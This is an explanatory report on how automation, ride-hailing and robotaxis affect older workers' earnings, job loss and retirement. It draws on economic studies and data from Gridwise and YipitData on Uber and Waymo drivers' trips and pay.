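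Companies tend to automate in bursts. Bessen and colleagues counted a burst in any year when a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on automation. Of the 35,567 firms they observed between 2000 and 2016, 29 percent had at least one burst. They compared workers at firms that had just automated with similar workers at firms whose burst came at another time, to avoid comparing growing, modernizing companies with those that never automate.

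Workers who had been with the firm for at least three years became more likely to leave it. Over five years, they lost on average 9 percent of one year's earnings, or a little under five weeks' pay. That average includes people who kept their jobs throughout, so those who lost their jobs must have lost much more pay. The losses were larger for older workers, people with a middle level of education and workers at smaller firms.

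In a 2020 draft, Bessen, Goos and colleagues put the average loss at 10 percent. Pay per day worked hardly changed. People lost income because they spent more days without a job, about 13 more over five years, or 22 percent more than the comparison group. State benefits, mostly unemployment insurance, replaced only about 15 percent of the lost earnings. After five years, workers at automating firms were also 0.3 percentage points more likely to have retired early, an increase of about 18 percent over the comparison group's rate of 1.7 percent.

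People hired less than three years before their firm automated lost nothing on average. They may have adapted more easily because they had fewer habits and skills tied to the old system. Firms may also have hired some of them with the new system in mind, in which case their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a 60-year-old who happened to start a bridge job shortly before the firm automated. The Dutch records don't include occupations, so Bessen and colleagues can't compare a cashier whose till was automated with an accountant in the same company.

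### When new technology helps an occupation but hurts its older workers

Some machines replace workers and others make them more productive. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by comparing the text of American patents with descriptions of the tasks in each job. It then matches each worker's exposure to each kind of machine with official earnings records.

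Technology that saved labour reduced the earnings of exposed workers of all ages, in offices as well as factories. Technology that made workers more productive increased an occupation's total pay, mainly because firms employed more people. New entrants earned more, but existing workers earned less, and the losses fell mostly on white-collar, older and better-paid workers. Kogan and colleagues attribute these losses to skills being specific to one generation of technology. For example, an experienced draughtsman loses his advantage when design software arrives, even if the firm then needs more designers.

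Older workers may not benefit from AI even though Pizzinelli and Tavares find that they are more often in occupations it is likely to help. An occupation can grow while the people who have been in it longest fall behind. The patent evidence suggests that in the past many older workers did not learn the new skills, or learned them but did not recover their earlier pay.

German factories are the main contrary case. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used German administrative records to compare local areas whose industries installed more or fewer robots. Manufacturing jobs disappeared, but new service jobs made up for them. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often doing different tasks in the same plant. Most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labour market. Factories hired fewer of them,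 and more went to university instead of vocational training.

Existing workers in Germany did well because their employers kept them and found them other work. People who need bridge jobs are looking to be hired, and in Germany people in that position found fewer openings. A 20-year-old could respond by spending another four years in education, but a 60-year-old has little time to earn back the cost.

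### Computers and early retirement

When offices adopted computers, older staff started using them later than their younger colleagues. *Computerization, Obsolescence and the Length of Working Life* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2021) compared how quickly older and younger workers adopted computers in different American occupations, and linked the gap to workers' later careers in the Health and Retirement Study. While older workers in an occupation were still behind, their wages suffered and more of them stopped working. The gap eventually closed as they caught up or retired and people who already knew computers grew older. Workers who were near retirement when computers arrived benefited less from this.

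Friedberg (2003), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, found that older people who used computers at work retired later than those who did not. Part of the reason may be that people who plan to keep working have more reason to learn, and Friedberg found that approaching retirement explained low computer use among the oldest workers better than age did. But she concluded that using a computer also led people to stay longer. Her result is consistent with Hudomiet and Willis's if computers lengthened the careers of workers who learned to use them and shortened the careers of those who faced the change without learning.

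In the Dutch data, bursts of spending on computers did not reduce workers' earnings or lead more of them to leave, unlike bursts of spending on automation. The study begins in 2000, when many older office workers had already been through the change to computers. That may be one reason it found so little effect.

Whether people leave work also depends on what they can live on. In Finland, Naomitsu Yashiro of the OECD and his co-authors found that older workers with more exposure to digital technology were more likely to leave employment. The effect was much stronger among those who could draw extended unemployment benefits until the earliest pension age. In *Phasing out*, van der Velde (2022) found that people in Germany and Britain whose occupations were exposed to automation retired only slightly earlier. Most displaced Americans have no long-running benefit like Finland's, so those who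 can't yet afford to retire have to find another job, and they may only be able to get a low-barrier one.

### Robots and the chance of moving to better-paid work

A worker can keep the same job and wage and still be worse off if the job no longer leads to better-paid work. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, a Brookings Institution article, using "career value", the total a person can expect to earn over a working life from a given occupation and place, with later earnings counted for less. For example, a job that pays $40,000 with a one-in-four chance of a move to a $60,000 job next year is worth $85,000 on average over two years, ignoring the discount for later earnings. A job that pays $42,000 with no prospects is worth $84,000.

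Petrova and colleagues estimated workers' chances of moving between occupations from more than 18 million résumés posted on job sites between 2000 and 2017, and combined these estimates with official wage data. Between 2000 and 2016, rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, but a falling chance of moving to better-paid occupations reduced it by $12,500. Production workers, for example, became less likely to move into management or engineering.

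Robots explain part of the decline. To separate their effect from other local problems, the economists used the spread of robots in European industries to predict where American firms would install them. One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two-thirds of the loss and poorer chances of advancement for the rest. Areas where career values fell also gave more support to Donald Trump in 2016.

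People with six to 20 years of experience lost the most career value. Those with more than 20 years were partly shielded, which Petrova and colleagues attribute to their accumulated skills and contacts. But career value is a poor measure of what a worker near retirement could lose, because few promotions remain. It also gives little weight to a modest job that pays the bills for three years. The article argues, for instance, that requiring human attendants in self-driving cars would not give taxi drivers a long-term career, but a 61-year-old waiting for a pension may not need one.

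### What carries over to AI

AT&T opened its first dial exchanges around 1920 but did not switch its last telephones to dial until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* attributes the delay to the many other parts of the business that depended on operators and to the cost of the equipment, which paid off only in larger markets. Robotaxis may spread in a similar way, since they have also started in big cities and need depots, mapped streets and local permission. A driver may therefore see nothing change for years and then face a new competitor within months. Software for call centres and offices faces fewer of these obstacles because a company can install it without rebuilding an exchange or buying a fleet.

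Older workers are also likely to have trouble finding new jobs this time, because that trouble does not depend on which machine replaced them. In American data for men from 2010 to 2019, Pizzinelli and Tavares found that unemployed men aged 55 to 69 were less likely to find a job in a given month than younger ones. A college-educated man aged 21 to 34 took just under three months on average, and an older one took about two months longer. Older men also changed occupation and industry less often. Some had reached the top of their field and did not want to move, so the low rate of switching reflects choice as well as difficulty.

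Clerks and machine operators who lost their jobs in the 1980s and 1990s could still drive, guard a building or work in a shop, because computers and robots could not do those jobs. When Uber arrived, taxi drivers faced new competition, but it came from other people, and someone who had lost another job could become an Uber driver. Now robotaxis and AI systems are moving into several of these jobs at once. The earlier studies measured workers' losses when these fallback jobs still existed, so their figures may understate the losses when automation removes both the original job and several of the alternatives.

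New kinds of work may appear, as they did for young women after the switch to dialling, and few people in 1920 would have predicted the job of medical stenographer. Feigenbaum and Gross also note that most present-day automation should arrive more gradually than the dial telephone, giving future workers time to choose different training. Both points are reassuring mainly for people who have not yet started their careers. The older operators lived in the same cities and the same growing economy as the young women who became typists and waitresses, but many were out of work ten years later.

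## How well does ride-hailing serve older people as a fallback?

Ride-hailing suits older people better as a stopgap than as a replacement for a career wage. People who lose income can quickly start earning through an app, and many use it to keep up with their bills. But drivers over 50 earn less per hour than younger ones, and most newcomers make little after costs. Nearly all of the evidence on older drivers dates from 2010 to 2019, before drivers faced much competition from robotaxis.

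### How many displaced workers start driving

Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Driving the Gig Economy*, matched the tax records of nearly all self-employed Americans without employees to state wage records from 2010 to 2016. They defined a driver as someone who took in at least $1,000 a year in the taxi and limousine industry, which includes Uber and Lyft. A new driver was someone with driving income in one year and none the year before. Because Uber reached some cities years before others, they could compare cities much as Feigenbaum and Gross did.

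Each year that Uber operated in a city raised residents' chance of becoming a driver by about 65 percent of the national average. The number of self-employed drivers rose from just over 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.3 million in 2019, according to *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Abraham and colleagues classed workers as displaced if they left an employer that shed at least 50 people, and at least 30 percent of its staff, in a single quarter of that year, such as a firm that shrank from 150 employees to 100. This definition includes people who happened to resign while their employer was shrinking, but it would miss a 58-year-old bookkeeper whom a small firm let go.

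Before Uber arrived, losing a job raised people's chance of becoming a driver by only about 4 percent of the industry's average entry rate, compared with 12 percent for other kinds of solo self-employment. One year after Uber arrived, the figures were 23 percent for driving and 17 percent for other self-employment. After four years, they were 79 and 29 percent.

These percentages make driving look more common among displaced workers than it was, because the average entry rate was so low. In a typical year, 58 of every 100,000 people who were not already drivers became one, while about 2,400 of every 100,000 people started some other solo business. Four years after Uber's arrival, displacement added about 46 new drivers for every 100,000 displaced workers, and about 700 people in other kinds of self-employment. Displaced workers chose driving much more often than before, but the great majority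 did something else.

Most new drivers had not been displaced. Among people who had earned only wages the year before, four years of Uber raised the number who started driving by about 180 per 100,000, roughly four times the increase from displacement. The published estimates don't separate displaced workers by age, so the effect on 60-year-olds could be larger or smaller.

### Is driving an older person's job?

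Taxi drivers were older than the average worker before Uber arrived, but the people who joined them afterwards were mostly younger.

| | Established drivers, 2011 | New drivers, 2011 | New drivers, 2016 | New to other solo self-employment, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 and over | 27% | 19% | 15% | 21% |
| Under 35 | 15% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Women | 6% | 15% | 25% | 47% |
| Born abroad | 83% | 67% | 42% | 21% |
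| Non-white | 60% | 53% | 42% | 24% |

*Self-employed Americans, from the tax records that Abraham and colleagues used. Established drivers also drove in 2010.*

Newcomers to any occupation tend to be younger than the people already in it, so it is fairest to compare new drivers with other newcomers. New drivers in 2016 were less likely to be 55 or over than new drivers in 2011 or people starting other solo businesses. But the number of new drivers a year rose from 50,000 in 2011 to 368,000 in 2016, so the number aged 55 and over still rose from about 9,000 to about 55,000.

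People who drive regularly for ride-hailing companies are older than those who do so only briefly. *Older Workers and the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and Oyer, 2019) studied 292,514 men who drove for Uber in 2016 and 2017, for at least 20 weeks in a year and an average of at least 10 hours a week. Their ages closely matched those of working men in a national survey, and few in either group were over 60. A Pew Research Center survey (2021), which covered delivery, cleaning and errands as well as driving, found that 30 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 had at some point earned money through an online platform, compared with 18 percent of those aged 30 to 49 and smaller shares of older people.

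The newest figures come from Lyft's *2025 Economic Impact Report* (2026), which draws on a survey of its drivers in the United States and Canada. Sixteen percent of drivers were 55 or over, compared with 23 percent of all employed Americans. Twenty-two percent of drivers were women, and 10 percent were retired. If nearly all the retired drivers were over 55, more than half of Lyft's older drivers were adding to a pension, and the rest were still working towards one. Eighteen percent of drivers of all ages said they drove to make money while between jobs.

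Lyft describes 76 percent of its drivers as people of color, including the 31 percent who are Hispanic. The 76 percent can't be compared directly with the 42 percent in the tax records, because Abraham and colleagues recorded race and Hispanic origin separately. The Lyft report doesn't give drivers' birthplaces, but 36 percent speak a language other than English at home.

Older Uber drivers are more likely than younger ones to be men. In a random sample of 49,515 Uber drivers old enough to claim Social Security in 2018 and 2019, only 15 percent were women, compared with 22 percent in a sample a few years younger (Beatty and Weill 2024, *Social Security and High-Frequency Labor Supply*). *From The Driver's Seat* (2026), from the Inter-American Development Bank, reports that most of the nearly 13,000 drivers in a survey run jointly with Uber in Latin America and the Caribbean were men of around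 40 who drove part-time. The pattern may be different in countries with older taxi workforces, such as Japan.

### Why drivers over 50 earn less per hour

Among the regular male Uber drivers that Cook and colleagues studied, hourly earnings hardly varied with age up to about 40 and then fell steadily. A 60-year-old earned almost 10 percent less per hour than a 30-year-old. These earnings are before Uber's commission and the cost of running the car, which the economists don't expect to change the pattern much.

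To find out why, Cook and colleagues examined individual trips in Chicago, where drivers aged 50 and over earned about 8 percent less per hour than younger ones. Accounting for the neighborhoods where people drove removed more than a third of the gap, and also accounting for the hour of the week reduced it to about 2 percent. Older drivers worked more in outlying areas and on weekdays during the day, and much less on Friday and Saturday nights, so they spent more unpaid time waiting between trips and earned less from surge pricing, which raises fares when passengers outnumber cars. Driving speed and experience on the app explained almost none of the difference. The researchers suspect that the remaining gap comes from local conditions they couldn't measure and from older drivers taking slightly longer to use the app and to get passengers in and out.

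Trip records show when and where people drove but not their reasons. A 62-year-old may avoid Saturday nights because he prefers to be at home, sees badly in the dark or doesn't want to deal with drunk passengers. He may be accepting lower pay in exchange for pleasanter hours, but if he can't work safely at night, he can't earn what a younger driver earns.

In ordinary jobs, by contrast, men's average hourly pay in the national survey rose until about 40, when it was roughly 120 percent higher than at 21, and then stayed level until 70. Even taxi drivers earned about 65 percent more at 40 than at 21. One explanation is that many employers have an unwritten promise to reward staff for staying, so they pay them less than their work is worth when they are young and more when they are older. Experienced workers also know their employer's customers, products and systems, which makes them more productive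 there.

Ride-hailing apps pay for each trip according to a formula, so neither advantage carries over. Someone who leaves an office job at 58 loses the higher pay that comes late in a career with one employer, and starts driving on the same terms as a 22-year-old. This loss is therefore much larger than the 10 percent pay gap between older and younger drivers.

Cook and colleagues caution that people who drive for Uber late in life may have been less productive than others their age to begin with. One of the three researchers had worked for Uber and still owned shares in the company.

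### What drivers take home

The average person who began driving in 2016 took in $10,460 that year and reported $8,360 in expenses, leaving $2,110, according to Abraham and colleagues. New drivers in 2011 made an average profit of $7,190. The drop is partly due to a change in who was driving. Three-quarters of the 2016 newcomers also had wages from a job that year, compared with 44 percent in 2011, and many drove for only a few months. Drivers could also deduct a standard 51 to 57.5 cents per mile, which can exceed what the car costs to run. Their actual profit was therefore probably more than $2,110, but few could have lived on it.

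Drivers old enough to claim Social Security earned about $245 a week in Beatty and Weill's sample, before costs such as fuel. They spent about 16 hours a week with the app on, so they made roughly $15 an hour. Their weekly earnings come to about $1,060 a month, compared with an average monthly Social Security payment of $1,479 in 2019.

A sum of that size can still affect when someone claims a pension. Most of the drivers in the sample would have permanently lost about a quarter of their monthly benefit by claiming at 62 instead of at their full retirement age of 66 or a little later. A 62-year-old who can cover the bills by driving and drawing on savings can avoid that cut. Beatty and Weill cite work by the economist Emilie Jackson (2022) as some evidence that people use gig work this way.

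Others claim Social Security while they drive. In national survey data, a quarter of taxi drivers and chauffeurs aged 62 received Social Security retirement income, as did 60 percent of those aged 65 and 80 percent of those aged 68 and over. People who claim before full retirement age lose a dollar of benefit for every two dollars they earn above a limit ($17,640 in 2019). About 80 percent of the Uber drivers below that age earned less than the limit that year, so the rule affected few of them.

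Older drivers worked about 2 percent less on average in the week their benefit arrived. Beatty and Weill attribute the drop mainly to about 1 percent of drivers, who cut their hours sharply, while most kept their usual schedule.

### Driving as a cushion after a loss of income

People often turn to driving when their finances are already getting worse. *Essays on Consumption and Labor Supply* (Koustas, 2018) used bank and card records from a personal finance app to follow about 20,000 gig workers, roughly 80 percent of them Uber or Lyft drivers. Their income from other sources began to fall about 12 weeks before their first gig payment, and their bank balances, minus credit card debt, dropped by more than $600 over the same period. Gig work brought in about $200 a week at first and about half that later, before fuel costs.

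The timing doesn't prove that a loss of income pushed people into driving, because some may have cut back other work to prepare for it. But Koustas later also found in tax records that gig work tends to start around large falls in other income (Economist Writing Every Day, *Current Research on the Gig Economy*, 2021).

Driving helped people keep up their spending when their pay fell. In a second analysis, Koustas found that the spending of people with a main job followed their pay from that job 82 percent less closely after they began driving. For example, a household that had cut spending by 3 percent when its pay fell by 10 percent would now cut it by about half a percent. All of the improvement came from periods when pay fell, as one would expect if people drove more in bad weeks. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported Koustas's finding that driving replaced 73 percent of lost main-job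 income on average.

The people in Koustas's data mostly still had a job, and the losses they were making up were often temporary. A 59-year-old who has lost a career job needs to replace a whole wage for years. The data don't include ages, so we can't tell from them how people in that position managed.

The Foster School of Business' *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net* describes a study by Fos, Hamdi, Kalda and Nickerson of people who had been laid off. Uber wouldn't say who its drivers were, so the economists used its rule that drivers' cars must be less than 15 years old. Owners of 14-year-old and 16-year-old cars are likely to be similar in most other ways, but only those with the newer cars could drive for Uber. The data covered about a quarter of American job separations from 2011 to 2017.

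Laid-off workers who could drive for Uber had about $689 less debt than similar workers in cities it had not yet reached. They were 3.3 percent less likely to draw unemployment insurance and 4.9 percent less likely to fall behind on payments. The effects were strongest in states with low unemployment benefits, where the weekly maximum could be as little as $235. The effects also appeared among people who returned to ordinary jobs within a year, which suggests that many used driving as a temporary measure.

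The estimates average over everyone eligible, including people who never drove, so the effect on those who did drive was probably larger. The car rule also limits ride-hailing as a fallback, because someone who has lost a job and owns only an old car must find the money for a newer one before earning anything.

### What happened to taxi drivers when Uber arrived

Taxi drivers lost income when it became easier for others to start driving. Abraham and colleagues followed drivers who had been in the industry in both 2009 and 2010, and split them into two groups at $12,000 a year in net earnings, which was about the midpoint.

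Four years after Uber arrived in a city without a cap on the number of taxis, drivers earning less than $12,000 were 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave the industry in a given year than if it had not arrived. Across all cities and years, about 16 percent of these low earners left each year. Four years of Uber also made low earners about 5 percentage points more likely to stop working altogether, so most of those it pushed out apparently did not move to other work. Some may have retired, since more than a quarter of established drivers were 55 or over, but the published results don't show how many.

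Drivers who earned $12,000 or more were no more likely to leave. But after four years of Uber in a city without a cap, they were earning about $1,200 a year less than they otherwise would have, almost 7 percent of their 2010 income. Low earners who kept driving lost a little over $600. Both groups also seem to have driven more. Abraham and colleagues roughly estimated miles from the expenses that drivers reported for tax, and found an increase of about 80 miles a week.

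The losses were smaller in cities that had capped the number of taxis. In those cities, apart from New York, low earners who stayed lost nothing, and high earners lost about a third as much as in cities without a cap. Before seeing the results, Abraham and colleagues thought the effect could go either way, because caps had kept out more drivers, whom Uber could now bring in, but may also have left more passengers unserved.

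In New York, established drivers earned slightly more after Uber arrived. The city required app drivers to hold the same kind of licence as other professional drivers, which meant passing a drug test, a medical and an exam after a 24-hour course. Uber brought in new drivers more slowly there than in other cities with caps.

### Why easy entry holds down pay

New York's rules protected existing drivers but made the job harder to get for someone who had just lost another one. Ride-hailing is useful as a fallback because it is easy to start, but that also keeps its pay low.

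A driver's hourly earnings depend on the pay per trip and the number of trips per hour. Suppose drivers get $10 a trip and complete two trips an hour, making $20. If the app raises pay to $12.50 a trip, they make $25 at first. The higher pay attracts more drivers, which economists call free entry, and they share the same passengers. Once each driver is down to 1.6 trips an hour, hourly earnings are back to $20, and newcomers have no further reason to join.

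A law in Seattle tested this in delivery work. From January 2024, apps had to pay couriers at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, with a minimum of $5 per job. A 20-minute, four-mile delivery had to pay at least $11.76 before tips. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) compared couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with others in Washington State, using data from Gridwise, an app that tracks gig workers' earnings across platforms.

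Average base pay per delivery doubled, but tips fell enough to cancel more than a third of the increase, partly because some apps stopped letting customers tip when they ordered. From the second month, regular couriers also made fewer deliveries, and their monthly earnings were no higher than before. Their hours on the apps did not measurably fall, and they waited longer and drove further between deliveries, at their own expense.

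New couriers made up a growing share of Seattle's deliveries after the law took effect, which fits the free-entry explanation. But total deliveries also fell, and several apps had added a fee of about $5 to each order. An and colleagues conclude that a minimum rate per job raises earnings only if newcomers can't enter freely and customers don't cut back much when prices rise. At least one of those conditions failed in Seattle, but their data can't show exactly how much new couriers and lower demand each contributed. They cite similar evidence from Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), who found that when Uber raised fares, new drivers joined and drivers waited longer for trips until hourly earnings returned to their earlier level.

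Higher fares don't necessarily reach drivers. Passengers paid nearly 10 percent more in 2025, while drivers' gross pay per trip rose by 3.6 percent, according to Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026).

Free entry also means that drivers' pay depends on what other work is available. If automation closes off office and call-centre jobs, more people are likely to turn to driving, and each driver will get fewer trips. Drivers also get fewer trips when passengers switch to another service, and trips per hour have already fallen in cities with robotaxis. In the simple version of the theory, some drivers then leave for other jobs until those who remain earn as much as before. But an older driver with few other options may have to accept the lower pay or stop working, as many of the low-earning taxi drivers did.

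## What have robotaxis done to drivers' work and pay?

By late 2025, drivers in the cities where robotaxis had run longest were completing about 5 percent fewer trips an hour than a year earlier, twice the national drop. Hourly pay had slipped in most of those cities. Later figures from San Francisco, which has the most robotaxis, show drivers earning more. Researchers have not yet separated the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these cities, so the size of the loss is uncertain. It may also affect many people who never started driving.

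### Where the robotaxis are

Drivers in many of the 15 cities that Waymo serves have faced little competition from robotaxis so far, because more than half of Waymo's cars are in the San Francisco area and Los Angeles. In September 2026 the company had over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and over 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens each in Denver, San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). It had about 4,000 cars in total in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Quartz reports that Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and two smaller companies also carry paying passengers in some American cities.

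Waymo took 15 percent of passengers' spending on app-booked rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles in June 2026, and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to estimates by the research firm YipitData. Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports these figures, citing *Business Insider*. A year earlier, YipitData put Waymo's share in San Francisco at 27 percent, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). Waymo probably didn't lose customers in between, because the older estimate covered only the zone where Waymo operated, as a chart published by the investment firm BOND shows, and that zone has since grown.

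Some Waymo passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home, so a 15 percent share of spending doesn't mean that drivers lost 15 percent of their trips.

### How drivers lose income without a layoff

Uber and Lyft drivers are contractors, so when demand falls, they wait longer between trips and earn less per hour online rather than being laid off. Some then work longer to make up the difference, while others cut their hours or stop driving for the apps.

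A driver who works 25 hours a week, completes two trips an hour and earns $12 a trip makes $600 a week. If trips per hour fall by 5.3 percent and pay per trip rises by 2 percent, weekly pay drops to about $580 and hourly pay falls by 3.4 percent (0.947 × 1.02 is about 0.966). The driver would have to work almost another hour each week to get back to $600. Car payments and insurance stay the same, so profit falls faster than pay. If those costs are $200 a week, the driver's profit falls by about 5 percent, from $400 to $380.

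Hourly pay can recover even if the lost trips never come back. Suppose robotaxis take 15 percent of trips and drivers eventually cut their total hours by 15 percent. The remaining drivers are as busy as before and earn the same per hour, but there is 15 percent less paid work. This is the reverse of the free-entry process on Seattle's delivery apps, and it makes hourly pay alone a poor measure of how robotaxis have affected drivers.

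Uber can also reduce the number of drivers by signing up fewer of them. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in June 2026 that the company was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, where passengers can get a Waymo through the Uber app, partly to protect the earnings of existing drivers. He has also said that drivers in those cities are making more money, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). If both statements are true, the people who lose out are those who would have started driving and now can't, such as a 60-year-old who has just lost an office job. German factories adjusted to robots in much the same way, by hiring fewer new workers.

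### What the earnings data show

Most of the evidence on pay comes from the earnings-tracking app Gridwise. In its first comparison, hourly pay from July 2024 to July 2025 fell by 3.8 to 6.9 percent in the four robotaxi cities it studied and rose by 1.0 percent nationally, according to *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, an article on The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers.

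Robotaxis can't explain all of the fall in drivers' pay, as Austin shows. Hourly pay there fell by 5.3 percent, yet drivers spent a slightly larger share of their time with a passenger in the car. Waymo had only about 100 cars in the city, and if they had taken enough trips to cut pay by that much, drivers should have spent longer waiting for passengers. Lower pay per trip fits the Austin figures better. At the time, companies were cutting incentive payments per trip, by 47 percent nationally and by about 33 percent in Austin.

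Gridwise (2026) published a second comparison in January that added Atlanta. In the last quarter of 2025, trips per hour were 5.3 percent lower than a year earlier in the five robotaxi cities and 2.6 percent lower nationwide. Los Angeles had the steepest drop, at nearly 10 percent, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. Gross hourly pay fell in three of the five cities but rose about 1.8 percent nationally. By this comparison, robotaxis could account for at most 2.7 percentage points of the fall in trips, since the rest also happened in places without them.

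By contrast, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that San Francisco drivers earned 16 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2024. The typical fare there stayed at $16.95, but Uber and Lyft's median fee per trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Across the five cities, average bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, more than offsetting a cut in other incentives from $0.41 to $0.18.

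In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data described in Tidmarsh (2026), *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*.

| | Waymo cars, September 2026 | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Gross hourly pay, late 2024 to late 2025 | Company's share of the fare, spring 2024 to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
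| San Francisco | over 1,200 | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | over 500 | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | over 300 | −5.3% | no fall | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | over 200 | not covered | no fall | −28.7% |
| National comparison | about 4,000 (October) | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

*Changes in Gridwise's measures, with fleet sizes from Herger and DiMauro. The national comparison in the last column excludes the five cities.*

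### Why the figures disagree

Uber and Lyft's share of the fare, shown in the last column of the table, is the best clue to why San Francisco and Los Angeles differ. The companies nearly halved their share in San Francisco, perhaps to keep drivers and hold fares down against Waymo, and barely changed it in Los Angeles. This partly cushioned San Francisco drivers, but they can't count on that money because the companies can raise their share again.

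The fee cut doesn't account for the whole gain in San Francisco. If all $1.46 had gone to the driver, pay for a typical trip would have risen by about a tenth, well short of 16 percent. Drivers may have worked more hours or completed more trips, or the mix of drivers may have changed. For example, three drivers who earn $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 a quarter average $4,000. If the one earning $2,000 stops driving, the average rises to $5,000 although nobody earns more.

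Gridwise's sample can't rule that out, because it covers only people who are still driving and still using the app, not those who quit or whom Uber never signed up. People who install software to track their earnings are also probably more committed than the average driver. The headline figures combine all ages, so they don't show whether drivers over 55 did better or worse.

Comparing robotaxi cities with the rest of the country can mislead, because Waymo chose large, mostly warm cities with many ride-hailing customers, and those cities might have diverged from small towns even without robotaxis. Gridwise acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other local changes.

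Drivers describe much larger losses than the averages show. Some experienced Austin drivers told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen by 30 to 40 percent in a year. Atlanta's drivers' union reports lower pay and longer waits since Waymo arrived in June 2025, but it has no combined figures, and one of its representatives told Axios that higher fuel and insurance costs could be part of the reason. Some drivers could have lost 30 to 40 percent even if the average loss is small. A driver who depends on short trips downtown loses more than one who works the suburbs, and a driver who stops working slow evenings loses weekly income that an hourly rate doesn't capture.

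### Do robotaxis take trips or add them?

The evidence with the clearest comparison group covers passengers, not drivers. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to compare regular Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix: 268 who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 and 9,493 who never did. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent among Waymo adopters and 13.2 percent among the others. The adopters' total trips rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person, which suggests that many of their robotaxi rides were extra.

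Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* used the same kind of data, card records, and found that the average Uber customer spent $189 in the quarter before their first Waymo ride and $174 a year later. It had no comparison group, so the drop doesn't prove that Waymo is taking Uber's business. YipitData's result suggests that some of the drop might have happened anyway.

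YipitData's study also has limits. The 268 Waymo riders already took 72 percent more Uber trips than the comparison group, and they chose to try Waymo, so they may have been travelling more for other reasons. The total combines Lyft and Waymo trips, so it could hide a fall in Lyft trips. The study also leaves out people who would have become Uber customers but went straight to Waymo.

Darth Sahara points out that public data don't yet combine drivers' trips, hours, waiting time and net pay for the same area. Economists could eventually estimate Waymo's effects as Abraham and colleagues estimated Uber's, by comparing cities that the service reached at different times. But that study came out eight years after its data ended, and after a similar delay, a good estimate would come too late for most of today's older drivers.

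### The jobs that robotaxis create

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told *The New York Times*, "We haven't eliminated jobs in those markets" (quoted in Burleigh (2026), *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*). This is hard to dispute in a narrow sense, because contractors who gradually leave don't appear in any count of lost jobs, but it reveals little about how much work drivers have left. Waymo has offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced drivers, which implies that it expects some drivers to be displaced.

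Mawakana points to the technicians, fleet operators and electricians whom robotaxis need. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated in 2024 that putting 9 million self-driving vehicles on the road over 15 years would create 114,000 jobs, including jobs building and distributing the vehicles. It put the ratio at about 190 jobs per 1,000 vehicles, but that counts only one year's output of 600,000 vehicles. Dividing by all 9 million gives about 13 jobs per 1,000.

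Lyft runs a depot in Nashville where staff inspect, clean and charge Waymo's cars and check the tires. A second depot was due to open in October 2026. At 80,000 square feet, it would be Waymo's largest, with about 70 full-time workers, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). Half of those workers, or about 35, would be former drivers.

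By a rough calculation, the new depot would probably provide less than a third as many hours of work as drivers would need to give the same rides. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September with at least 2,100 cars, or about 24 rides per car. A driver completing two trips an hour would need 12 hours to match one car, so 100 cars do about 1,200 hours of driving work a day. Seventy full-time depot workers put in about 400 hours a day between them, a third of that total, and a depot of that size probably serves more than 100 cars. The comparison overstates the loss to drivers, since some robotaxi rides are new trips.

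Two former drivers at the existing depot preferred their new jobs. Chauncy Thompson liked having consistent hours. Jonathan Baines, who had driven for Lyft for more than a decade, missed talking to passengers but liked the work better. Lyft arranged the interviews, so they were unlikely to include people who disliked the change.

Many drivers in their sixties would find it harder to switch to depot work. Cleaning and inspecting cars means hours of standing, bending and reaching, while driving can be done sitting down. Beatty and Weill's older Uber drivers worked part-time, whereas depots need people for full shifts. Even at $15 an hour, full-time work also pays about $31,000 a year, which would put someone who had claimed Social Security early over the earnings limit that most older Uber drivers stayed under.

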